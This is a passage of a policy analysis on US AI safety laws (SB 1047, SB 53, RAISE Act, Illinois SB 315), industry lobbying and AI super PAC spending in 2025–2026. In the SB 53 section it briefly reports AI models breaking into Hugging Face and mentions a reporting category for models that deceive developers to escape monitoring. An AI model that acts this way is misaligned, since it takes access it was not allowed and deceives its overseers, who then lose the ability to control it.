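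The final penalty clause was weaker than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic was willing to let the state enforce the duty to publish a protocol even if nobody had been hurt. Under the final text, a company that published nothing would have faced a court order but no penalty until its failure caused harm or an imminent threat. Either somebody else wanted a weaker clause than Anthropic did, or legislators weakened it more than they needed to.

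OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill on 21 August, after these amendments, so the letter cannot have caused them. But in it OpenAI thanked Wiener's staff for "engagement with us over the last several months", so the company may have influenced the text earlier in ways that are not on the public record.

### Which changes were repairs

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives a reason for nearly every change. Nathan Calvin, who wrote it, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had a motive to present concessions as improvements. Some of the changes clearly were improvements. A developer cannot list every test before training starts, because it learns what to test for as the model takes shape. The rule on uniform prices had little to do with catastrophes, and Calvin wrote that both start-ups and larger companies had objected to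 it. Another amendment permanently exempted anyone who spends less than $10 million on computing power to adapt an existing model, which mostly helped people working with open models.

Removing the penalty of perjury mainly took away an argument against the bill. Some critics had claimed that developers could go to jail for honest mistakes in their safety documents, but perjury requires a knowingly false statement. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists this among the false claims about the bill.

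The change in the standard of care was a concession, but it also fixed a problem with the bill. Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, and the final one required "reasonable care" to prevent it. Brookings judged that the old standard was probably stricter but that courts have centuries of precedent for the new one, so the likely result was less rigour on safety and more legal certainty. Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and how much one worries about unpredictable lawsuits.

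Other amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, instead of only sending them to the regulator as in earlier drafts. Auditors would have to follow binding state rules and could face penalties for knowingly misrepresenting their findings. Companies would be unlikely to ask for these changes if they were dictating the text.

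The bill also had critics besides companies. In a letter dated 19 August and published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), several members of Congress told the Assembly's speaker that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but that "substantial problems with the underlying construct" remained. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), argued that the bill would harm American innovation.

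These critics are hard to separate from the industry. OpenAI quoted Zoe Lofgren's objections at length in its letter and cited Nancy Pelosi's, and politicians may have borrowed arguments from companies too. Still, Governor Newsom was hearing objections from members of his own party and a respected scientist, so he had reasons to doubt the bill apart from industry lobbying.

### The veto

OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should handle dangers such as biological weapons because they are national security matters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) similarly called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. Newsom rejected this argument in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

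He gave three other reasons. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. It applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. And it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

Newsom's complaint about smaller models resembles one from the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and CCIA later said they had argued against SB 1047 on the grounds that small companies can build risky models too. But it is hard to believe that this complaint was decisive in his veto of SB 1047, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, has a revenue threshold that leaves out more small developers than SB 1047 did. SB 53's requirements also depend no more on where a system is used than SB 1047's did.

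Newsom may have thought narrow coverage was acceptable in a law with light duties, in which case his real objection to SB 1047 was the weight of its duties. Companies would have wanted him to think that, but a cautious governor might also think it about an industry that a state watchdog expected to add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The same article reports that 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to SB 1047, but the veto message cannot show how much any of them influenced his decision.

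Newsom's request for better evidence fits his later conduct, since he commissioned an expert report and signed a bill based on it. He chose Li to lead the working group that wrote the report, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The report, published in June 2025, backed independent assessment of developers, incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protection. It compared AI with the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about cancer. These positions count against the suspicion that industry got what it wanted when a critic of the earlier bill was asked to help design its successor. The group recommended stricter rules than SB 53 contains, so the bill must have lost its tougher clauses somewhere else.

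### What SB 53 lost in seven weeks

SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025. On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) considered amendments that added yearly audits and a fuller system of penalties, and Wiener accepted them. By 5 September much of this had been removed.

| | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
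|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish its reasoning | Allowed, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments |
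| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must disclose whether it can | No specific duty |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, for a narrower set of incidents |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Damages | Attorney general may sue for them | No provision | No provision |

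SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. Under SB 53, the state can fine a company for failing to publish or follow its framework, even if nobody has been hurt.

The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the smaller fine. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, which makes the report much less useful for preventing injuries. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could remove its safeguards with further training.

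The same limit applies when a developer loses control of a model. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the loss-of-control category would not have covered the incident. A separate category, for models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, might have covered it. This change is hard to describe as fixing a defect, although it does spare companies from reporting minor intrusions.

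The revenue threshold is harder to blame on the industry as a whole. In July the committee set it at $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. After it rose to $500 million, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet complained that the bill now left out risky models from small companies. These groups had large members, which would rather not be the only companies covered. Anthropic's chief executive, by contrast, said his company had proposed an early version of the exemption.

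SB 53 also matches several requests that Anthropic had made unsuccessfully for SB 1047. Developers have 15 days to report incidents, contractors have no whistleblower protection, and cloud companies do not have to check their customers. But in August 2024 Anthropic had also warned that disclosure rules alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and suffer only public disapproval. It wanted a stronger incentive as well, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 has fines of up to $1 million but no new liability. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill's choice of disclosure over "prescriptive technical mandates".

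Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 put into law the commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. That helps explain why the law is easy to comply with. It still has some value, because a company under commercial pressure can no longer quietly abandon those commitments.

### The audit clause

The deleted audit requirement is a good case for applying Carpenter and Moss's three-part test, which covers the public interest, the shift in policy and the industry's part in causing that shift.

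In July, the Assembly committee argued that an audit requirement would serve the public interest because developers should not be the only judges of whether they follow their own safety plans, just as teachers do not let students grade their own exams. The committee could turn out to be wrong, for example if auditors never find anything the published plans had not already revealed. The best objection at the time was that very few people were qualified to audit an AI developer. The committee accepted this and delayed the requirement until 2030 so that a market for auditors could develop. Legislators later deleted the requirement, although the delay had already dealt with its best-known defect.

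The changes to the bill's text clearly favoured the industry. The July version would have required a developer to let an outsider check its compliance every year, but the final law only requires it to describe how it uses outside assessors.

The evidence on cause is unusually direct. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), dated 11 September, states that legislators had narrowed the bill "To address opposition concerns", and lists the loss of the audits first among the changes. Every registered opponent in that analysis, including those that would have accepted an amended bill, was a business or trade group. Committee staff wrote the analysis before Newsom signed the bill, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate what lobbyists had achieved.

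There is no proof of who asked for the deletion. The trade groups mentioned an earlier letter of 12 July, but that was four days before the hearing on the audit amendment. Their September letter, as the committee quoted it, does not discuss audits, which had already been removed from the bill. A spokesman for Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had given technical help and Wiener had spoken to TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions".

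The governor's office matters most on that list, because Newsom could veto the bill and had vetoed the previous one. If his staff asked for the deletion, companies caused it only to the extent that they had persuaded his staff. Wiener may also have accepted the audit clause in July expecting to give it up in September. If so, comparing the final bill with the July text overstates what the public lost.

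Even so, the clause probably passes the test, because the committee's own explanation is good evidence that the industry caused at least part of the shift. But nobody can show that Anthropic, TechNet or any other named organisation got the audits removed, or that Newsom would have signed the bill with the audits in it.

### New York follows California

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California legislators were still amending SB 53. The New York bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. It was stricter than SB 53 on stolen models, because developers had to report a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even if no one had been hurt yet.

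Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it does not ban unsafe releases. Its main duties apply above the same revenue threshold as those in California's SB 53. In her announcement, Hochul said the law built on California's framework and gave the two states a common benchmark while the federal government failed to act.

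The numbers support her explanation. Both states cut their fine from $10 million to $1 million, and California did it first. If lobbyists and the governor's staff had negotiated New York's fine from scratch, they could have ended up at $2 million or $5 million. New York almost certainly copied California's figure, so whoever persuaded California's legislators to cut their fine also helped cut New York's, perhaps without speaking to anyone in Albany.

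Copying does not rule out lobbying in New York, because companies wanted uniform rules. In its 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI argued for rules that were "clear and consistent nationwide". Once one large state has a light law, a company can ask the next state to match it rather than ask for a weak law. Legislators can agree in good faith, since conflicting rules do impose costs and a shared standard is easier to enforce.

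But Hochul did not adopt everything companies liked about the California law. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Anthropic had told California in 2024 that such a short deadline would probably distract the people dealing with an incident.

Removing the ban on unsafe releases was a bigger change than cutting the fines, and there is less evidence about its cause. California's law had no such ban, so a wish to match that law would explain the removal. Objections from developers would also explain it, because the ban would have required them to decide before each release whether a court might later call the risk unreasonable. Either cause would have produced the same text, so telling them apart would take correspondence between the governor's office and the companies, or an account from someone who was in the negotiations.

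### Why Illinois kept its audits

Illinois's SB 315 includes the audit requirement that California deleted from its bill. The Illinois audits start in 2028, two years earlier than California had planned. Legislators kept the requirement despite NetChoice's objections. Meanwhile, technology companies were spending record sums on lobbying in Washington.

Those sums cover only federal lobbying, so they are a poor guide to what happened in Illinois. The positions of individual companies probably mattered more. In 2025 Anthropic was the only major developer to publicly support California's SB 53, and OpenAI wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks instead of its own rules. In 2026 both companies endorsed Illinois's SB 315. A trade group has a much harder time persuading a legislator that audits are unworkable when two of the companies that would be audited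 support the bill.

Audits had also become more practical. Since January 2026, California had required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so auditors could check whether companies followed them. Illinois legislators were adding one duty to rules that the companies were already following elsewhere, while SB 1047 would have introduced the frameworks, the audits, the release ban and the liability all at once.

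The audits are also fairly lenient. SB 1047 would have made auditors follow binding state regulations, whereas Illinois relies on general auditing standards, which hardly exist yet for AI safety. Illinois did pass a stronger law, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its audit requirement, perhaps partly because it would not burden them much.

Illinois therefore disproves the claim that industry opposition always prevails, but not the claim that legislators avoid rules the leading developers strongly oppose. A better test of the second claim would be a state that enacted a release ban or new liability when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all objected. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2024, but Anthropic no longer objected to it by then, and the governor vetoed it. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, so opponents have at least the 2027 session to seek a delay or repeal.

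## Does industry money decide votes and elections?

Industry spending is less effective at passing new laws or deciding well-known races than you might expect from its size. It seems more effective at getting meetings, delaying bills and helping little-known candidates in primaries. The AI industry's record in 2025 and 2026 mostly fits this pattern, although much of the money came from two camps that wanted different rules, and their spending partly offset each other's.

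### What studies of lobbying and donations find

When a company lobbies hard and wins, the lobbying may have caused the win, or the company may have lobbied because it already had a good chance. John de Figueiredo and Brian Richter's review, *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (2014), treats this as one of the main obstacles to measuring influence. The better studies each address part of this problem.

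Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, chose 98 issues before the outcomes were known, by asking a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues for four years. Policy had not changed on about six in ten of the issues by the end. A side's resources were only weakly related to whether it won, and defending existing policy predicted success much better.

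One of their explanations was that rich interests had won many of the earlier fights, so existing policy already suited them. AI, however, had hardly any earlier policy, so a developer that wants no federal safety duties benefits from the status quo without having won anything. It loses that advantage when it asks Congress to override state laws. It has also lost it in California, where SB 53 is now law and repealing it would require another bill.

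Blocking a bill is also cheaper than passing one, because supporters have to win at every stage and an opponent at only one. If each of five stages took $2 million of lobbying to win, supporters would have to spend $10 million and an opponent only $2 million. Opponents also don't have to agree on a text, as supporters do, and the critics of the Great American AI Act wanted completely different things.

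Lobbying can be profitable even when it barely changes a bill's chance of passing. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), by the economist Karam Kang, uses data on federal energy legislation in 2007 and 2008, and the energy industry's lobbying on it, to estimate a model of how much companies spend to change a policy's chance of becoming law. The effect of spending on that chance was real but very small, yet the average return was over 130% because the policies were worth so much. For example, a company that spends $2 million to cut the chance of a $1 billion cost by half a percentage point saves $5 million on average, a return of 150%, even though the bill's fate would almost certainly have been the same without the lobbying. AI companies' continued spending on lobbyists therefore shows that they expect to profit, but they could do so even if their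 lobbying rarely changed an outcome.

There is only limited evidence that campaign donations change how legislators vote. Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues reviewed about 40 studies in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In three cases out of four, donations had no statistically significant effect on votes or reduced support for the donor's position. But recorded votes are only the last stage of a bill. In *Buying Time* (1990), Richard Hall and Frank Wayman studied House committees and found that donations were associated with more effort from members who already agreed with the donor. Influence at that stage would matter a great deal for AI safety bills, because most never get a vote.

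*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a randomly chosen group of offices that the visitors were donors and left this out for the rest. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew. Because chance decided which offices knew, knowledge of the donations must have caused the difference. The experiment did not measure whether the visitors changed any votes.

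Kalla and Broockman later combined 49 field experiments on voters in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on whom people choose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Persuasion worked better in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party and many are unknown. An industry that wanted to use its money well would therefore spend it in primaries.

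### The 99–1 vote

The AI industry's clearest test in Congress came before it had any large super PACs. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

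The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the idea. Marsha Blackburn had agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, then withdrew her support the day before the vote. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, and its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Its real support was probably below half the Senate, so the technology leaders who wanted it still lost, on a bill that needed only a simple majority.

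The defeat fits the research on lobbying quite well. The companies were asking for a change, so they had to win at every stage. The Greene episode suggests they did better while few people were paying attention.

The cryptocurrency industry did much better in Congress in the same weeks, and its success is one of the best examples for people who think election money changes votes. In 2024, its super PAC network, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and Brown lost his seat. In June 2025, 18 Democratic senators voted for a bill the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, and the President signed it in July.

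But the stablecoin bill gave the industry federal rules to operate under, and no group of governors was campaigning against it. The AI moratorium threatened laws states had already passed. Brown was also running in a state that Trump won by about 11 points. Fear of Fairshake may have moved some of the 18 Democrats, but the contrast with AI suggests that such fear works best when there is little organised opposition.

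### Two networks with different aims

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025, a month after the moratorium failed. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put its initial funding at more than $100 million. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, reported that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also gave money. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

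Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and in February 2026 Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic stipulated that its donations to the nonprofit could not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an investigation for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026). This probably doesn't limit how much the network can spend on elections, because if Anthropic pays for staff and issue campaigns, Public First can save other donors' money for candidates.

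These two networks are only part of the total. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculated that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* also listed super PACs that Meta funds in Texas and California, and another in California that Google and Meta both back. Campaign Legal Center describes this as a small group of megadonors trying to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies. That is accurate, but the donors prefer different policies, so the $180 million does not measure pressure against regulation.

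Each network has one arm for each party, and their ads can make opposite appeals. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat, covers more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, promoted a Utah candidate as having "fought back against MAGA", while an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "MAGA warrior". A voter who chose either man because of these ads was not endorsing any view of AI, but the candidate knows who paid for them.

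Most of the money went to primaries. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on them, mostly in competitive races, and that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) also relayed Sledge's finding that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections by 26 October, though it reported $34 million in hand. Leading the Future had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

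The campaign experts Sledge interviewed thought the networks had held back because AI had become so unpopular. That is plausible, but the 5% figure is also roughly what you would expect from a well-advised donor. Most House seats are safe for one party, so the primary decides who holds them, and primaries are where advertising seems to work.

In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, had spent about $747,000 on Gober by late February, nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf, Texas Tribune (2026) reported. He won the nomination in a crowded field. In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by little more than 1,000 votes on primary night, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The advertising could easily have accounted for a lead that small, but so could almost anything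 else in the campaign.

### The Bores race

The networks spent $21.3 million, or 42% of their primary money, for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former Palantir employee, was the lead author of the RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat the party was certain to keep. He lost on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 35.0% to 39.1%, according to a count cited in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

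Bores lost, although most of the $21.3 million was spent to support him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that Public First spent roughly $13 million for him and Leading the Future roughly $8 million against him. (Stan later put Public First's spending at about $15 million.) Other groups favourable to AI rules, among them a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, brought the total for Bores to about $19 million, more than twice the AI-related spending against him.

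This is weak evidence that money doesn't decide elections, because outside spending on the two sides was nearly equal. Outside groups spent about $19 million supporting Bores and $18 million opposing him or supporting his main rival, Lasher. The $18 million includes $10 million from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. We can therefore infer very little about what either side's spending would have achieved alone.

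Leading the Future's attacks may even have helped Bores. The group had spent $1.1 million before Public First's Democratic arm put in its first $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Nathan Calvin, who worked on California's SB 1047 and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin thinks the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning the seat.

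Calvin wants AI rules, so he has an incentive to tell the story this way. Little-known candidates also tend to gain support as a primary approaches and voters start paying attention. Still, the attacks made Bores nationally famous, and without them probably nobody would have spent $19 million on him.

Whether the result was a defeat for AI regulation depends mostly on Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported that he co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. LegiPlex's *Micah Lasher Authored & Sponsored Legislation* lists him as a co-sponsor of the Assembly version, A06453. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you", and according to Rogelberg he promised to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores.

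Lasher may be stricter than Bores on some questions. Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard* describes several Lasher bills that Bores voted against, including limits on how banks use AI in lending and how employers use it in hiring. Bores mostly objected that they were too broad. The author hosted a fundraiser for Lasher, so the comparison is hardly neutral, but the votes suggest that Bores was more interested in regulating frontier models than in regulating AI generally.

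Leading the Future therefore spent $8 million and got a member of Congress who is likely to vote for much the same AI safety laws as Bores would have. Supporters of those laws did lose a candidate who knew the subject well enough to write bills. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, also told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to say it elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". But neither network's advertising offers much evidence of what voters thought. Some flyers attacked Bores from the left over his work at Palantir, and people who voted against him for that reason were not voting against AI rules.

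### Why a high win rate proves little

Both networks had strong records in the primaries. According to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, and 25 of the 26 whose primaries were over had won. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

A committee can get a high win rate without changing a single vote. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and five who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect about 92% of them to win. A win rate is informative only when compared with how the same candidates would probably have done without the committee's money.

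Leading the Future backed many likely winners. For example, it pledged $1.5 million to three candidates in reliably Republican districts, two of whom President Trump had already endorsed, according to Fox News. All three faced primary opponents, so the money may have helped, but a presidential endorsement is a strong rival explanation for a win in a Republican primary.

The clearest example is the crypto super PAC Fairshake, whose spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of its 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), the independent researcher Molly White sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of 18 competitive ones. Picking sides at random in 18 even races would yield nine winners on average.

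In *Election results*, White examined primary spending by crypto and AI groups in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but 28% of their dollars went to the losing side.

The dollar figures can also mislead, in the opposite direction, by making the money look less effective than it was. A committee has little reason to spend heavily on a candidate who is comfortably ahead, and it spends most when its candidate is in trouble. A large share of its money will then be spent on candidates who lose, even if it helped every one of them.

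Backing a safe candidate can still benefit a donor. The candidate will probably hold the seat for years, and a donor who helped at the start can expect a friendly reception. If Kalla and Broockman's experiment applies to super PACs, Leading the Future may gain more from 25 grateful members in safe seats than from beating one opponent in Manhattan. A win rate doesn't measure that benefit, which would appear in committee work and the wording of bills after January 2027.

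### The November results

The day after the November election, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by then. They had spent $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners.

This was mostly a defeat for the crypto industry. More than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending against Sherrod Brown, who won his race to return to the Senate from Ohio. White lists about $7 million in AI spending across the nine lost races, with none in three of them, including Ohio.

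The table shows the AI money in the competitive races on White's list.

| Race | AI money | Outcome for the money |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
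| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 against her in the general election | Mixed |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Won |

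Stan, using White's tracker, puts all AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so these races account for only a small part of it. Leading the Future spent more in South Carolina than in any other competitive general election, and Stan puts the spending there at $4.8 million. The network spent about $10 million on general elections, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

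The Democratic candidate won eight of the nine races in the table, so party predicts the results better than anything about AI does. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own candidate lost in Alabama, and the groups that backed losing candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas did not belong to Leading the Future. Most Republicans backed by either camp lost. If the same committees had backed the same candidates in a good year for Republicans, they would probably be claiming credit for the Senate results.

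Brown's two races come closer to a fair test, although the money came from the crypto industry. He lost in 2024 with about $40 million spent against him and won in 2026 with $64 million spent against him. The second time, he faced a different Republican opponent and the national mood had changed, and those differences evidently mattered more than the additional $24 million.

OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors of AI money in politics, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already concluded in October that this money was clearly not working, according to Stan.

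### Data centres as a rival explanation

AI money may have failed in November because voters were angry about data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that voters chose to halt, restrict or ban data centres in all but one of the 41 local and state ballot measures on the subject on election day. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) judged that this anger helped Democrats win Congress.

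In South Carolina, the anger may have caused AI money to hurt the candidate it supported. The winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and almost $5 million in spending from AI investors must have made the nickname easier to believe.

However, Democrats also won Senate races in Ohio and Texas, where White lists no AI money, so the South Carolina result does not need an explanation specific to AI. The ballot measures are a poor guide to the whole country, because they took place where residents already cared enough to demand a vote. The advertisements show only what Democratic candidates thought would work. If advertising in general elections has almost no effect, that applies to the ads against data centres as much as to those AI companies paid for.

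Utah also has a counterexample. Representative Blake Moore won his Republican primary in June against a challenger who had made a huge proposed data centre a central issue. Moore had not directly opposed the project, though he wanted local communities to have a say over its water use.

Opposition to data centres is also different from support for frontier safety laws. A voter who worries about water and electricity bills may never have thought about audits of AI models. Politicians and campaigners nonetheless claim a broader mandate. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), Lori Trahan, the House Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, argued that voters had backed AI guardrails. In a commentary listed among Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* coverage, the AI researcher David Krueger went further, saying voters wanted a pause on AI itself. Both claims look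 optimistic, because a pre-election survey cited in Rogelberg's article ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues by importance.

Legislators may act on their reading of the November results even if it is wrong. A member of Congress who believes that AI companies' money loses elections has less reason to fear it, while one who sees 25 colleagues enter safe seats with Leading the Future's help may still want the same help in 2028. The results give some support to both views, and the new Congress has yet to vote on an AI safety bill.

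## Did threats deter lawmakers, companies and campaigners?

Threats can explain weak AI laws only if someone who felt threatened acted differently as a result. The best example is a Republican bill in Utah that died in early 2026 after the White House objected. Most other legislators, companies and campaigners who came under pressure carried on, at least in public. The best-known defeat for AI safety legislation came before any of the threats.

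### The executive order against state laws

After Congress twice declined to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to discourage them himself. On 11 December 2025 he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money.

The lawsuits would come from the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The President could not create new grounds for striking down a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law conflicted with existing federal regulations, unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or was unlawful for some other reason.

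Most of the money was in a $42 billion federal broadband programme. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with a listed law would lose broadband funds meant for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep one of these grants by promising not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

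| Part of the order | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | The Justice Department set it up on 9 January |
| List of onerous state laws | 11 March | Commerce had not published it by 24 April |
| Conditions on broadband money | 11 March | Commerce had not released them by 29 September |
| FTC statement on state laws that alter AI outputs | 11 March | The FTC missed the deadline and later proposed a statement |
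| Review of a national reporting standard | 90 days after the list | Could not fall due until Commerce published the list |
| Proposal for Congress | No date | The White House released four pages in March |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) noted that these assignments were hard because agencies had little time to design new policies that would survive in court. The FTC's eventual proposal warned companies that they might be deceiving consumers if they steered a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

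The Justice Department has done more. In April it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, the only state law the order named. It did not immediately answer when asked whether this was the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that in August the department backed xAI again, in a case against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. Neither law is about catastrophic risk, but the order also offered a way to attack the frontier laws. It asked Commerce to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

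By late September, the Commerce Department had repeatedly missed its own deadlines for guidance on the remaining broadband money, which held up as much as $21 billion, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). The delay affected states whether or not they had AI laws. This would have weakened the threat to withhold broadband money, because a state that dropped an AI bill to protect its share would still have been waiting for it.

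Roll Call also reported that only Illinois and California still lacked final agreements for the programme's main round of funding. This looks suspicious because both have frontier laws, but both have also quarrelled with the administration about many other things, and New York, which has a frontier law too, had its agreement.

### The Utah bill

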